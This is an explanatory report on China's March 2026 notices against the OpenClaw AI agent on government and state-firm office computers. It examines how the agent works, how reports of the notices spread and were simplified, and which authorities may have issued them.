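# China's March 2026 notices against OpenClaw on state office computers

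## What is OpenClaw, and how did it reach Chinese offices?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, takes instructions through a chat app and carries out tasks with the user's files and accounts. An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions such as running commands or sending email, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. By early March 2026 it was a craze in China. Bloomberg and Reuters reported on March 11 that government agencies and state-owned firms there, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing it on office devices.

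A government agency in China is a ministry, commission or bureau of the central government, or one of its counterparts in the provinces, cities and counties. A state-owned enterprise is a company that the central government or a local government owns or controls. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees the central government's large non-financial companies. It does not oversee the biggest state banks, which are listed companies supervised by the financial regulators. The state holds a controlling stake in these banks, mainly through the Ministry of Finance and an investment company called Central Huijin.

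### How it works

*‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) calls OpenClaw "an agentic harness". OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the user picks one from an AI company. The harness supplies instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far.

OpenClaw keeps a program called the Gateway running in the background. According to *Gateway architecture*, a page of the project's documentation, each machine runs one Gateway, which holds the connections to all the user's chat apps (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and others). The operating system can restart it if it stops. An incoming chat message starts what OpenClaw's *Agent loop* calls a run. The program first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, background files, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either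 a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the action on the machine and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until there is a final answer to post in the chat or the run reaches its time limit, which the documentation gives as 48 hours by default. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) likewise describes the model as interpreting and planning, while the local program opens browser sessions, calls outside services, and reads and writes files.

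OpenClaw's *Skills* defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions that teaches the agent how to use a tool. Some skills come with the software, and users add others, often from online collections such as ClawHub. The program loads these instructions into the prompt, so the model can receive a stranger's instructions along with the user's own.

Suppose a clerk in a purchasing department, on the train home, sends a message in a workplace chat app asking OpenClaw to find this week's three supplier quotes in the clerk's email, put the prices into the comparison sheet and send it to the department head. The Gateway on the clerk's office computer receives the message. OpenClaw builds the prompt, adding a spreadsheet skill if the clerk has installed one, and sends it to a model on the servers of the company the clerk has chosen. The model returns an instruction to search the mailbox.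 OpenClaw runs the search through the clerk's own account and sends the text of the quotes to the model, which extracts the prices and generates an instruction to open the sheet on the disk and fill in three cells. In another round, the model writes the covering note and OpenClaw sends the email. A message in the chat then tells the clerk that the job is done. The documentation describes approval gates for operating system commands, but the clerk need not touch the computer during the task.

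Throughout, the agent worked with the clerk's own access to mail and files. It also sent the text of the quotes to a model outside the office. In OpenClaw's announcement of its present name, Steinberger promised users "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." That is true of the program and its records, which stay where the user puts them, but not of the text the model reads, unless the user also runs the model locally. The software permits this, but it takes a powerful machine. The agent's access and the transfer of data outside the office both weighed heavily with the Chinese authorities later.

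### From weekend project to foundation

By Steinberger's account, the software began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". The assistant built on it was named Clawd, a pun on Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and the software became known as Clawdbot. Anthropic's lawyers asked for a name change. According to the project's history, the software became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw on January 30. The mascot was a lobster throughout, and the name Moltbot refers to the way lobsters moult. Some early security warnings predate the last change, so the software may appear in them under an earlier name.

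The project kept growing through its name changes. At the end of January, Steinberger said it had over 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. By March 2 it had 247,000 stars. The release under the new name also added support for two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, some weeks before the craze in China took hold.

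In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent", and that he was still setting up the foundation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on February 15 that the company would keep supporting the project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Anyone could still copy the code, alter it and sell services built on it, and Chinese firms were already doing so.

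### Raising lobsters

Chinese users called setting up an agent and training it to their needs "raising a lobster." Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) says Chinese cloud companies rushed to embrace OpenClaw after Steinberger moved to OpenAI. That timing fits other accounts, in which the contest began around the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February. Social media filled with claims that an agent could edit videos, answer customers, grade homework and trade shares around the clock.

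Most newcomers could not install OpenClaw without help, and many queued for it. The best-documented queue was at Tencent, the company behind the chat app WeChat. On March 1 Tencent offered its cloud staff several hundred trial vouchers, and they claimed them all in under 20 seconds, then began asking how to install the software. The cloud team planned a session for colleagues outside the Shenzhen headquarters on March 6, opened it to the public and posted a teaser video, which went viral. In an interview in Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*, Zhong Yucheng, a director in Tencent's cloud business, said people began lining up at nine in the morning. The team had trained ten volunteers but ended up with nearly thirty, and each person took 20 to 30 minutes instead of the planned five. Zhong said the team completed more than 500 installations.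 He thought about 80% of those who came had no technical background, among them a retired engineer in his sixties and a mother with a pushchair. The China Daily reporter Cheng (2026), in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*, put the crowd at nearly 1,000, so perhaps half of them went home with a working agent. On March 11, the day news of the notices broke, people were queuing for the same service at the Beijing headquarters of the search company Baidu.

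Others paid to have OpenClaw installed. On Chinese e-commerce sites, remote installation cost 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) and a home visit about 500 yuan. One programmer in Beijing turned installing OpenClaw into a business with over 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Installers also charged to remove the software.

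The cloud companies had a more obvious commercial interest. An agent uses five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, by CFR's figures, and tokens are the units of text that model companies bill for. It also needs a machine that stays on. Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and the retailer JD.com all began renting out servers for OpenClaw. Tencent's documentation, as quoted by the newsletter China Innovation Watch, says the application is free but users pay for servers and model calls. Cheap Chinese models made those charges affordable. Yang Fangxian, founder of the company 53AI, estimated in Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) that two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. That is a more than sixtyfold difference, but two tasks are a small sample. Estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, put Chinese prices at between a fifth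 and a twentieth of American ones.

### The Chinese versions

Within days the same companies, and several others, were offering their own versions of OpenClaw. They sold them as "one-click installers". The main change, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*, was that a Chinese language model replaced whatever the user would otherwise have chosen. Tencent offered ordinary users WorkBuddy, an office assistant, and QClaw, which lets people direct an agent from inside WeChat or its sister app QQ. Alibaba's cloud arm offered CoPaw and a phone app, JVS Claw, for people who cannot code. Moonshot and MiniMax, two startups that build language models, brought out Kimi Claw and MaxClaw. ByteDance offered ArkClaw, and Baidu offered DuClaw, which runs in a web browser without installation. The phone makers Xiaomi, Honor and Huawei followed with announcements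 between March 6 and March 11.

So the word "lobster" in a Chinese news report of that month may refer to different arrangements. One is Steinberger's program running on somebody's laptop, with access to the whole disk. Another is the same program on a rented server, where it can access only what its owner uploads or connects. A third is a product such as Tencent's WorkBuddy, which is closed-source and, according to Ding Ning, who heads the company's AI products for developers, works only inside folders the user has designated. An instruction against "OpenClaw" on office computers plainly covers the first arrangement, but whether it covers the other two depends on its wording.

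### Into the office

Much of what OpenClaw does is office work (mail, calendars, documents, reports), and by early March software companies were bringing it into the apps that Chinese offices use. ByteDance's Feishu and Tencent's WeChat Work, the chat apps of many Chinese employers, both added links to it. Feishu ran daily tutorials from March 6, released a trial plug-in and raised its limit on free use, according to Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026). The same report describes a February trial of WorkBuddy with more than 2,000 of Tencent's non-technical employees.

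OpenClaw was free, and an employee with help could install it on a laptop in half an hour. Office workers stood in the Shenzhen queue alongside students and pensioners. Some employers also pushed staff to use it. Steinberger told Bloomberg that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". This is his impression, and he has an interest in the matter, but it is not implausible. Feishu's chief executive, Xie Xin, was more cautious. In a post that KrASIA's *What is OpenClaw?* quotes, he wrote that an agent on a personal computer and an agent inside an enterprise "are completely different things", and that security would determine whether agents could enter the workplace.

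There is little evidence of OpenClaw use in state offices specifically. A local official told KrASIA that colleagues were by then mostly using Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for daily work, a year after their government had pushed them to adopt the Chinese model DeepSeek. This shows that civil servants were comfortable with AI tools, but not that they were running OpenClaw.

Nor do the usage figures help much on this point. Most of them come from security firms that scan the internet for installations that outsiders can reach:

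| Date (2026) | Who counted | Worldwide | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | over 21,000 | second to the US |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | the largest share |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | no total given | 85,000 (US: 48,900) |
| March 13 | Ministry of Public Security centre | over 200,000 | about 23,000 |

The January count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the February one from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and the mid-March figures from CFR, which relays them. Together, they show China overtaking the United States in February and pulling well ahead in March. However, the ministry's figure for about the same week in March, reported in Zhao (2026), *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, gives China barely a quarter of SecurityScorecard's number. Differences in what each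 scanner counts as a live installation could account for some of the gap, but neither source explains it. The national counts are also hard to interpret because scans record where the server is, and Censys attributes part of the national pattern to where cloud companies keep their machines.

None of these figures is a count of users. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes its running tally as a display of exposure, and the true number of installations must be higher, probably much higher. Tencent Cloud alone had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on its small rented servers, according to China Innovation Watch. According to the project's documentation, only the machine running the Gateway can connect to it by default, so an installation that keeps this setting is invisible from outside. The scans would miss a copy on a bank clerk's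 computer behind the bank's firewall.

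## What did the notices say, and whom did they cover?

The text of the notices does not appear to be public. Outsiders know their terms only from two news reports published on Wednesday, March 11, 2026, one by Bloomberg and one by Reuters, both citing anonymous sources. Both say that state bodies had warned staff in the preceding days to keep OpenClaw off office devices, but the rules they describe varied by workplace. Some workplaces banned the software, some only advised against it, and some let employees use it with permission.

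### The two reports

Bloomberg published first, and The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reprints its report in full. Bloomberg's account of the notices relies on "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because they were discussing "a private announcement". Bloomberg does not say how many people there were or what jobs they held, but there were probably at least three, since it credits certain details to "some of the people". They may have read a notice themselves or only heard about one from a colleague, which makes a good deal of difference to how reliable their accounts are.

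Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a two-sentence Reuters item, repeated Bloomberg's main claim and cautioned that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Later the same day Reuters ran a longer report, credited partly to its Beijing newsroom, with two sources of its own, neither of whom had permission to speak to the media. One, from a government agency, described what had happened at that workplace, which is the closest either report comes to first-hand testimony. The other, whose employer Reuters does not identify, described what regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises.

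Bloomberg Law's copy of the Bloomberg story, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), is time-stamped 6:38 a.m. UTC, mid-afternoon in Beijing, and the "(2)" in its headline suggests that it was not the first version. Reuters therefore went from being unable to verify the story to having two people who supported the core of it within the day. A warning that only a few officials had seen would have been harder to confirm so fast. Bloomberg and Reuters may still have spoken to some of the same people, so their sources can't all be counted as separate witnesses.

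### The terms

Bloomberg's broadest claim is that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, "including the largest banks", had received notices warning them, for security reasons, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. It attributes this to its sources as a group. Reuters describes the agencies and enterprises as warning their staff rather than receiving notices. Both accounts could be true if these bodies received an instruction and passed it on to staff, and Reuters' source on the state firms did say that the instruction came from regulators. But some employers may have acted on their own after reading the public warnings.

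Some of Bloomberg's sources said that several of the bodies also had to "notify superiors if they had already installed related apps", so that security checks could be carried out and the software then possibly removed. It is not clear who had to report to whom. Read strictly, the sentence means that an organisation such as a bank would report to the authority above it, but it could also mean that an employee would tell a manager. The first would in practice require the second, since a bank's head office cannot report installations it does not know about. Reuters' sources did not mention reporting, checks or removal.

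The strictest terms also come from some of Bloomberg's sources. They described a ban on installing OpenClaw that applied to "certain employees", among them people who worked for state banks and for some agencies. It covered their computers at work, and also their own phones if these were "using the company's network". As Bloomberg describes it, the ban would not have covered a phone kept on mobile data, and it looks like an ordinary measure to protect an internal network from the devices that connect to it. Reuters' source on the state firms also spoke of personal devices, "in some cases", but Reuters reports no limit to the office network, and "devices" would include a laptop at home. Some employers may have gone further than others, or the source or an editor may have left out the limit.

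One person told Bloomberg that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Reuters' report neither confirms nor contradicts this. It is the least supported claim in the two reports, and the oddest, because an employer's notice normally binds only its employees. Bloomberg does not specify which of the families' devices the ban covered, who told the families about it, or whether the military personnel themselves had received a similar order.

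Other notices were milder. According to Bloomberg's sources, they did not ban OpenClaw outright and required only approval before use. Bloomberg's report does not specify who could give approval or on what grounds. Reuters' source at the government agency said there was no outright ban there either, but staff had been warned about the risks and advised not to install the software. Unlike an approval rule, this advice could be ignored without breaking a rule, but it also seems to have come with no way to get permission.

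| Body or people | Device | Strictness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | Office devices | Warning against installation | Bloomberg: its sources as a group, number not given |
| Several of these bodies | Not stated | Duty to report existing installations, for checks and possible removal | Bloomberg: some of its sources |
| Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and agencies | Office computers, and personal phones on the employer's network | Ban | Bloomberg: some of its sources |
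| Families of military personnel | Not stated | Ban | Bloomberg: one person |
| Recipients of other notices, kind of body not stated | Not stated | Approval needed before use | Bloomberg: its sources as a group |
| State-owned enterprises | In some cases personal devices too | Instruction from regulators not to deploy | Reuters: one source |
| One government agency | Not stated for this agency | Advice not to install, no outright ban | Reuters: one source, from that agency |

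The effect on an individual depended on the employer. Suppose the purchasing clerk from the earlier example works at a bank with the strictest terms. The clerk is not allowed to install OpenClaw on the office computer or on a phone that uses the office network, and may have to report a copy that is already installed. At the agency where Reuters' source works, the clerk is warned about OpenClaw but can still use it. Under an approval rule, the clerk has to ask first, and a department head who wants the three quotes compared by evening might well agree.

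Neither report shows which of these was the usual case. The only quantities they give are "several", "certain" and "other". Bloomberg describes the warnings first and the approval rule last, but that order isn't evidence that approval was the exception.

### Whom the notices covered

Neither report names a recipient. "The largest banks" would ordinarily mean Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China, but Bloomberg does not list them. Bloomberg is also the only source for the claim about banks. Reuters' two sources spoke of a government agency and of state-owned enterprises, and the longer Reuters report does not say that banks were involved.

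"Government agencies" could mean only the ministries in Beijing or include offices as local as a county bureau, and neither report specifies the level. Reuters said it was unclear how widespread the ban was, whether the restrictions would affect the local governments that were offering subsidies to companies building on OpenClaw, and whether they meant the end of all government use of the software. In the week before the story broke, a research centre under Shenzhen's municipal health commission had held an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended. A public body of that sort might have received a notice a few days later, or none at all.

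The two short news reports do not list private companies, universities, schools or Communist Party offices among the recipients, but they also give no evidence that these organizations were exempt.

Both reports place the warnings "in recent days", which on March 11 probably means the week before, and neither gives the date of any single notice. The variety of terms suggests that different offices issued many notices, possibly on different days.

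### Did the notices cover the Chinese versions?

The reports do not make clear whether the notices covered only Steinberger's program or also the rented copies and the Chinese products built on it. The only relevant phrase, "related apps", is Bloomberg's English paraphrase, and the original Chinese wording could be broader or narrower.

Bloomberg used such terms loosely. Its opening sentence described restrictions on "OpenClaw AI apps", and it later wrote of companies from Tencent to JD.com "rolling out OpenClaw apps". Its reporters therefore counted the Chinese companies' offerings as OpenClaw apps, and may well have meant to include them in "related apps". But an official who drafted a notice may have defined the term differently.

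The ban on phones is a slightly better clue. The original OpenClaw runs on a computer, and a phone only sends it instructions. The products that people in China would install on a phone that week included Alibaba's JVS Claw, and phone makers were announcing their own agents. A rule against installing OpenClaw on a phone makes most sense if its drafters had products like these in mind. But the drafters may simply have written "computers and phones" out of habit, as is common in security rules.

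A bank employee could use an agent on a rented server, such as Tencent's cloud, without installing it on an office device, and could still give it the password to a work mailbox and direct it from the office. Bloomberg's wording, which concerns installation on office devices, would not cover this, but "deploy", the word Reuters used for the state firms, would.

The clearest case of a Chinese government office using OpenClaw is in Shenzhen's Futian district, and it counts against a broad reading of the notices. Reuters, citing a March 8 report in the state-owned Southern Daily, noted that the district had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants' work. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes the product, DinTal Claw, as a localised version of OpenClaw. It was launched on the weekend of March 7–8 as the latest in a line of "AI Digital Employee" tools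 that the district had begun in 2025 with the Chinese model DeepSeek. The article, which praises the tool's efficiency, appeared on the Shenzhen government's website on March 13, two days after the news of the notices.

A city government that believed OpenClaw and all its derivatives were banned from public offices would probably not have advertised the Futian system. The notices may have covered only software that employees installed for themselves, not systems that a government had chosen, adapted and put into service. Or Futian may have had the approval that some of the notices required. Perhaps no notice had reached the district, or the website's editors had not heard of one. The case is evidence against a total ban across the Chinese state, but it does not show what the notices said about the Chinese versions.

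### Confirmation and denial

Both news agencies asked MIIT, the industry ministry, and SASAC, the state-assets commission, for comment. Neither replied immediately, and no later reply appears in the coverage. No bank or agency has publicly confirmed or denied receiving a notice.

OpenClaw does not appear in the published transcripts of the Chinese foreign ministry's press conferences for March 11, 12 and 13, although reporters usually put awkward questions to the government at these daily events. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on March 11, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records Bloomberg's reporter asking about American missile defences in South Korea. In the March 12 transcript, Reuters and Bloomberg asked about trade investigations and the war in Iran. The transcripts may be incomplete, since the ministry edits and publishes them itself,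 and the ministry is not responsible for office computers at banks.

A question about the notices would probably not have produced much. At the March 12 session, AFP asked about a similar report, that Chinese oil refiners had received instructions to suspend exports. Guo said he was not familiar with it and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities". When officials respond this way to questions about unpublished instructions, their silence about a particular instruction is little evidence for or against its existence.

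### How the notices became a ban

The notices differed, but within a few weeks many readers would have learned simply that China had banned OpenClaw from government computers. This simplification came partly from the original reports. Bloomberg opened by reporting that "Chinese authorities" were moving to restrict the software, as if one authority had taken one step. It described the differences between notices only in later paragraphs, so anyone who relied on the headline and opening sentence would have missed them. Reuters referred to "the ban" a few lines after quoting a source whose agency had no ban.

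Some news coverage omitted or played down the notices' softer terms. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), published on March 12, opens by saying that authorities have "moved to bar" installation and mentions the approval rule only further down. A summary at the top of the page, labelled as AI-generated, says they "have barred" installation. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* puts the ban in its headline, uses the milder "warned" in the text and omits the approval rule. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* carried Bloomberg's full text, but its subheading applies the ban to "office computers & personal phones" and leaves out the phone ban's limit involving the employer's network, which appears a few paragraphs below.

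Some reports also identified the unnamed authorities as the central government. The Star's *China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI* (2026), from March 13, says "the central government" issued the warning "on Wednesday". The news broke that Wednesday, but the original reports had put the notices in the days before it. Tom's Hardware likewise attributes to Bloomberg a warning by the central government, and it quotes an analyst's remarks to Bloomberg that are not in the March 11 report. Both pieces may therefore draw on a later Bloomberg story, and Bloomberg's reporters may have learned more by then about where the notices came from. If so, they did not share it. The Star still attributes the information to people familiar with the matter, and it cites no document and names no office.

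The German site heise online reports in *AI bot hype in China* that CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, had advised authorities, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices. It cites both a CNCERT notice on WeChat and Bloomberg's report, which had not mentioned CNCERT. CNCERT had published a warning about the software, but the instruction to state bodies and banks comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Combining the two makes a private instruction look like a public one, with a known author and a text that anyone could look up.

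Later accounts reported the ban as fact, without citing the anonymous sources. On March 29, The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026) said regulators "have already banned" the software for the staff of state firms and government agencies. The sentence follows a passage on guidelines that China's cyberspace authorities had published that week, so a reader would naturally assume that these authorities issued the ban. About two months later, CFR's analysis said OpenClaw was banned "for state-owned enterprises" but did not say the ban covered government agencies. Chinese regulators may have tightened the rules in the meantime, which would make the unqualified wording correct, but neither publication cites a new order or a source for one.

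## Who issued the notices?

No one has publicly identified who issued the notices. Bloomberg attributed the restrictions to "Chinese authorities", and Reuters' source on the state-owned enterprises spoke only of "regulators". There were probably several issuers. Regulators seem to have warned the firms and banks they supervise, and many employers then seem to have made their own rules. This inference is based on which Chinese bodies can instruct which others, and on how well the reported terms fit each possible issuer.

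SASAC and MIIT did not answer questions, which does little to show who issued the notices, and neither report mentions a question to the banking regulators. The word "regulators" is also loose. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) applies it to CNCERT, which publishes warnings but does not supervise banks or ministries. An employee at a state firm might have used the word just as loosely.

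### Who can instruct whom

Chinese ministries and commissions hold equal rank, so one cannot ordinarily give orders to another. Each has authority over a subject, such as telecoms, or over a group of firms. If oil companies, banks and ministries all received instructions from above, the instructions came either from one of the few bodies with authority over all of them or from several bodies.

SASAC holds the central government's shares in about a hundred large groups, including the oil companies, power grids and telecoms carriers, and can instruct them directly. It is technically an owner, not a regulator, but Reuters' source may not have made that distinction. Provinces and cities have their own commissions for the firms they own. SASAC has no authority over other ministries or the largest banks.

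MIIT regulates telecoms, the software industry and data security in manufacturing. It can require a telecoms carrier to fix a security flaw, and it issues public advisories through the NVDB. But it has no general authority over how a bank or another ministry runs its offices.

The financial authorities are the obvious candidates for the notices to banks. According to Chambers' *Financial Services Regulation 2025* (2025), the People's Bank of China, the central bank, is responsible for monetary policy, payment systems and risks to the financial system as a whole, while the National Financial Regulatory Administration supervises banks and insurers, and a separate commission supervises the securities business. Either the central bank or the Administration could have written to the largest banks about OpenClaw, but neither could have instructed an oil company or a county bureau. The central bank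 issued a warning about AI in finance that week, separate from the notices, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited the South China Morning Post.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has a much wider reach. China's Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work across the government. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, chaired by Xi Jinping, which gives it more standing with other ministries than an ordinary regulator has. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) notes that CNCERT works under it. The CAC also gives instructions without publishing them. In September 2025, unnamed sources said it had told technology companies to cancel orders for an Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).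 Nobody has named it as the issuer of the OpenClaw notices.

Two other civilian bodies have authority over all kinds of organisation, each on a narrow subject. The Ministry of Public Security runs the scheme under which organisations grade their computer systems by importance and register the more important ones with the police. The state secrets administration oversees how agencies and firms handle classified information. The administration is a weaker candidate because neither news report mentions state secrets, and Chinese law already forbids connecting a classified computer to the internet, so OpenClaw could hardly have run on one with an outside model. It can't be ruled out, though, because secrecy officials also worry about what staff put on ordinary office computers.

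The armed forces report to the Central Military Commission rather than to a ministry. Every agency, firm and bank can also set rules for its own equipment without outside permission.

| Possible issuer | Government agencies | Large industrial state firms | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASAC | No | Yes, those owned by the central government | No |
| MIIT | No | In telecoms and industry | No |
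| Central bank and financial regulator | No | No | Yes |
| CAC | On cybersecurity | On cybersecurity | On cybersecurity |
| Ministry of Public Security | On protecting computer systems | On protecting computer systems | On protecting computer systems |
| State secrets administration | On classified information | On classified information | On classified information |
| Military authorities | No | No | No |
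| The body's own management | Its own offices | Its own offices | Its own offices |

A single body could have issued all the notices to government agencies, industrial firms and the largest banks. No regulator supervises all of their business, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security have authority over all of them on cybersecurity, which includes the use of AI agents on office computers. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also instruct every ministry and, through the ministries, the firms.

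### A central order, passed down

The CAC may have sent one circular to the ministries, SASAC and the financial regulators, which each forwarded it to the bodies below them. This would explain why staff at very different organisations heard about OpenClaw within the same few days, as both news agencies reported. It would also explain the reported duty to "notify superiors" of installed copies, since those reports could go back up the same chain. Bloomberg's phrase "a private announcement", in The Star's reprint, would fit a single circular, but it is probably just a stock phrase, because the same report also mentions "other notices".

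The differing terms are harder, though not impossible, to reconcile with a single order. Central orders often leave the details to the recipients, and cautious managers tend to make a vague warning stricter, so central advice could become an approval rule in one office and a ban in another. An agency is much less likely to weaken a central ban, since that would be risky, yet the agency where Reuters' source worked had only advised staff against using the software. If there was one central text, it was probably mild, and lower-level offices probably added the bans.

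### Parallel orders from several regulators

Reuters' source used the plural, "regulators", and separate instructions from SASAC, the financial authorities and others would naturally differ. Some independent evidence also suggests that regulators wrote to banks. On March 12, a day after news of the notices broke, the financial news site GMT Eight reported in *Banks have received risk alerts from regulatory agencies about "lobster" risks* (2026) that some banks had received such alerts. It did not name the agencies either.

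GMT Eight's summary, the closest thing to a notice's text published so far, describes a security alert rather than a ban. Regulators warned that the initial version of OpenClaw had several security holes, and asked all departments to look into their use of "related products", install updates promptly and close the holes. They would have had no reason to ask for updates to software they had forbidden. Either this was a different document from the ones Bloomberg's sources described, or some banks imposed stricter rules than the regulators had asked for.

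GMT Eight's *Lobster” Contained* (2026) supports the latter reading. It reported on March 25 that several banks had received supervisory notices and "some implemented internal prohibitions", so by its account the banks imposed the bans themselves. But it cites no source and names no bank, and the claim could be an inference from the Bloomberg report, which was already out by then.

Parallel orders are a weaker explanation for differences between government agencies, because a ministry has no sector regulator above it as a bank does. If one agency banned OpenClaw and another only advised against it, the difference must have come from the agencies' own managers or from whichever cross-government body had written to them.

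### Separate decisions

Each body may also have reacted on its own to the public warnings, without being ordered to. This would fit Reuters' wording, which says that agencies and state firms warned their own staff. It would also fit the variation in the notices' terms, because hundreds of managers working separately would be unlikely to settle on the same rule.

Banks in particular did not need a notice, because their internal networks already strictly restricted access to AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to several banking professionals who spoke to Liao and Chen. Their March 11 article presents this as normal practice and mentions no new instruction. At the same time, computerised trading teams at some brokerages were exploring the software for organising data, writing reports and researching strategies. A uniform order to the whole financial sector would have made these experiments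 awkward, though the brokerages may have been private firms or may not yet have heard about the order.

According to Coinlive, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, one of the largest state banks, issued its own warning urging caution about OpenClaw on March 10, before news of the notices broke. The warning covered excessive permissions and investment, so it was probably meant more for customers than for staff.

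One employer, a Shanghai university, clearly turned a public warning into its own notice. Its IT office circulated *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Advice on the safe use of the OpenClaw agent software"), whose opening closely follows CNCERT's advisory of March 10. The office added dangers that do not appear in accounts of that advisory, such as paid installers who plant malware on the customer's machine. Many state bodies could have adapted a public warning in the same way.

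However, the notices could not all have been responses to CNCERT's advisory. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) dates the advisory to the evening of Tuesday, March 10. Bloomberg's story was online by mid-afternoon on Wednesday, and by then notices had been going out for days. Earlier warnings could have prompted them. Reuters refers to repeated warnings from central regulators and state media, and on Monday the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, had run a long interview with an IT official about the dangers of AI agents in sectors from finance to energy.

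Reuters' source on the state firms attributed the instruction to regulators. If that single account is right, at least some employers did not act on their own initiative.

A combination of these explanations accounts for more of the evidence than any one alone. On this account, regulators, perhaps prompted by the CAC, warned the bodies they supervise. Those bodies, and others that had only read news reports, then decided how strict to be. This would also explain why nobody has named the issuer. If the purchasing clerk from the earlier example worked at a bank, the message would most likely have come from the bank's own IT department. Unless it cited a higher authority, the clerk could not have told whether it originated with a regulator, the CAC or a worried manager.

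### The military families

Bloomberg reported, citing one person, that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. If this is true, it suggests that more than one body issued the notices. SASAC and the financial regulators have no authority over soldiers or their families, whereas the armed forces can order soldiers to keep software off devices at home, which would affect their families too. An authority above both the banks and the army, in practice the Party leadership, could have covered everyone in a single order, but the notices would then probably have been more uniform.

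An agency or a defence company might instead have told its own staff that the rule applied especially to anyone with a relative in the armed forces, and the story may have been exaggerated as people repeated it. One person's remark is not enough to establish which of these happened, or that the military issued a notice.

### What CNCERT advised

Some news outlets have wrongly named CNCERT as the issuer, and none has named any other body. heise online, for example, said CNCERT had given the advice to state bodies. It also described Bloomberg's sources as people who had seen the instructions, but Bloomberg had called them only "familiar with the matter".

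Accounts of the advisory agree on its recommendations, which did not include a ban on installation. Jiang reports that CNCERT advised institutions and individual users to take precautions "when deploying and using OpenClaw", which assumes that they would go on doing both. TechNode lists the same kind of measures: isolating the software on the network, protecting passwords, checking where plug-ins come from and installing patches. The Hacker News (2026) gives the fullest list, which also includes keeping OpenClaw's management port off the public internet, running the program in a container (a sealed-off part of the machine) and switching off automatic updates for skills. None of these accounts mentions an instruction to state bodies.

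The mistake is easy to understand. CNCERT singled out finance and energy as sectors where a break-in could paralyse whole business systems, and many of the large firms in both are state-owned. Its advisory and Bloomberg's story also came out within a day of each other. The Hacker News covered both in one article, but attributed the precautions to CNCERT and the report of office restrictions to Bloomberg.

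Later events may have made the error seem true. On March 22, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines, which *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes as recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage* reports that they advise against installing OpenClaw on everyday office computers. But that advice was for ordinary users, was not an order, and came eleven days after the news of the notices.

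The National Internet Finance Association of China issued its own warning on March 15, too late to be the source of the notices, though the two could also be confused. GMT Eight calls the warning a "direct prohibition" on using uncertified agents in core financial work, while *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector* (Du, 2026) describes it as a call for caution. The association has the central bank's backing, but Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) identifies it as a self-regulatory body. An AI-generated summary on the same page calls it a "regulator" instead.

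### Were they "central government notices"?

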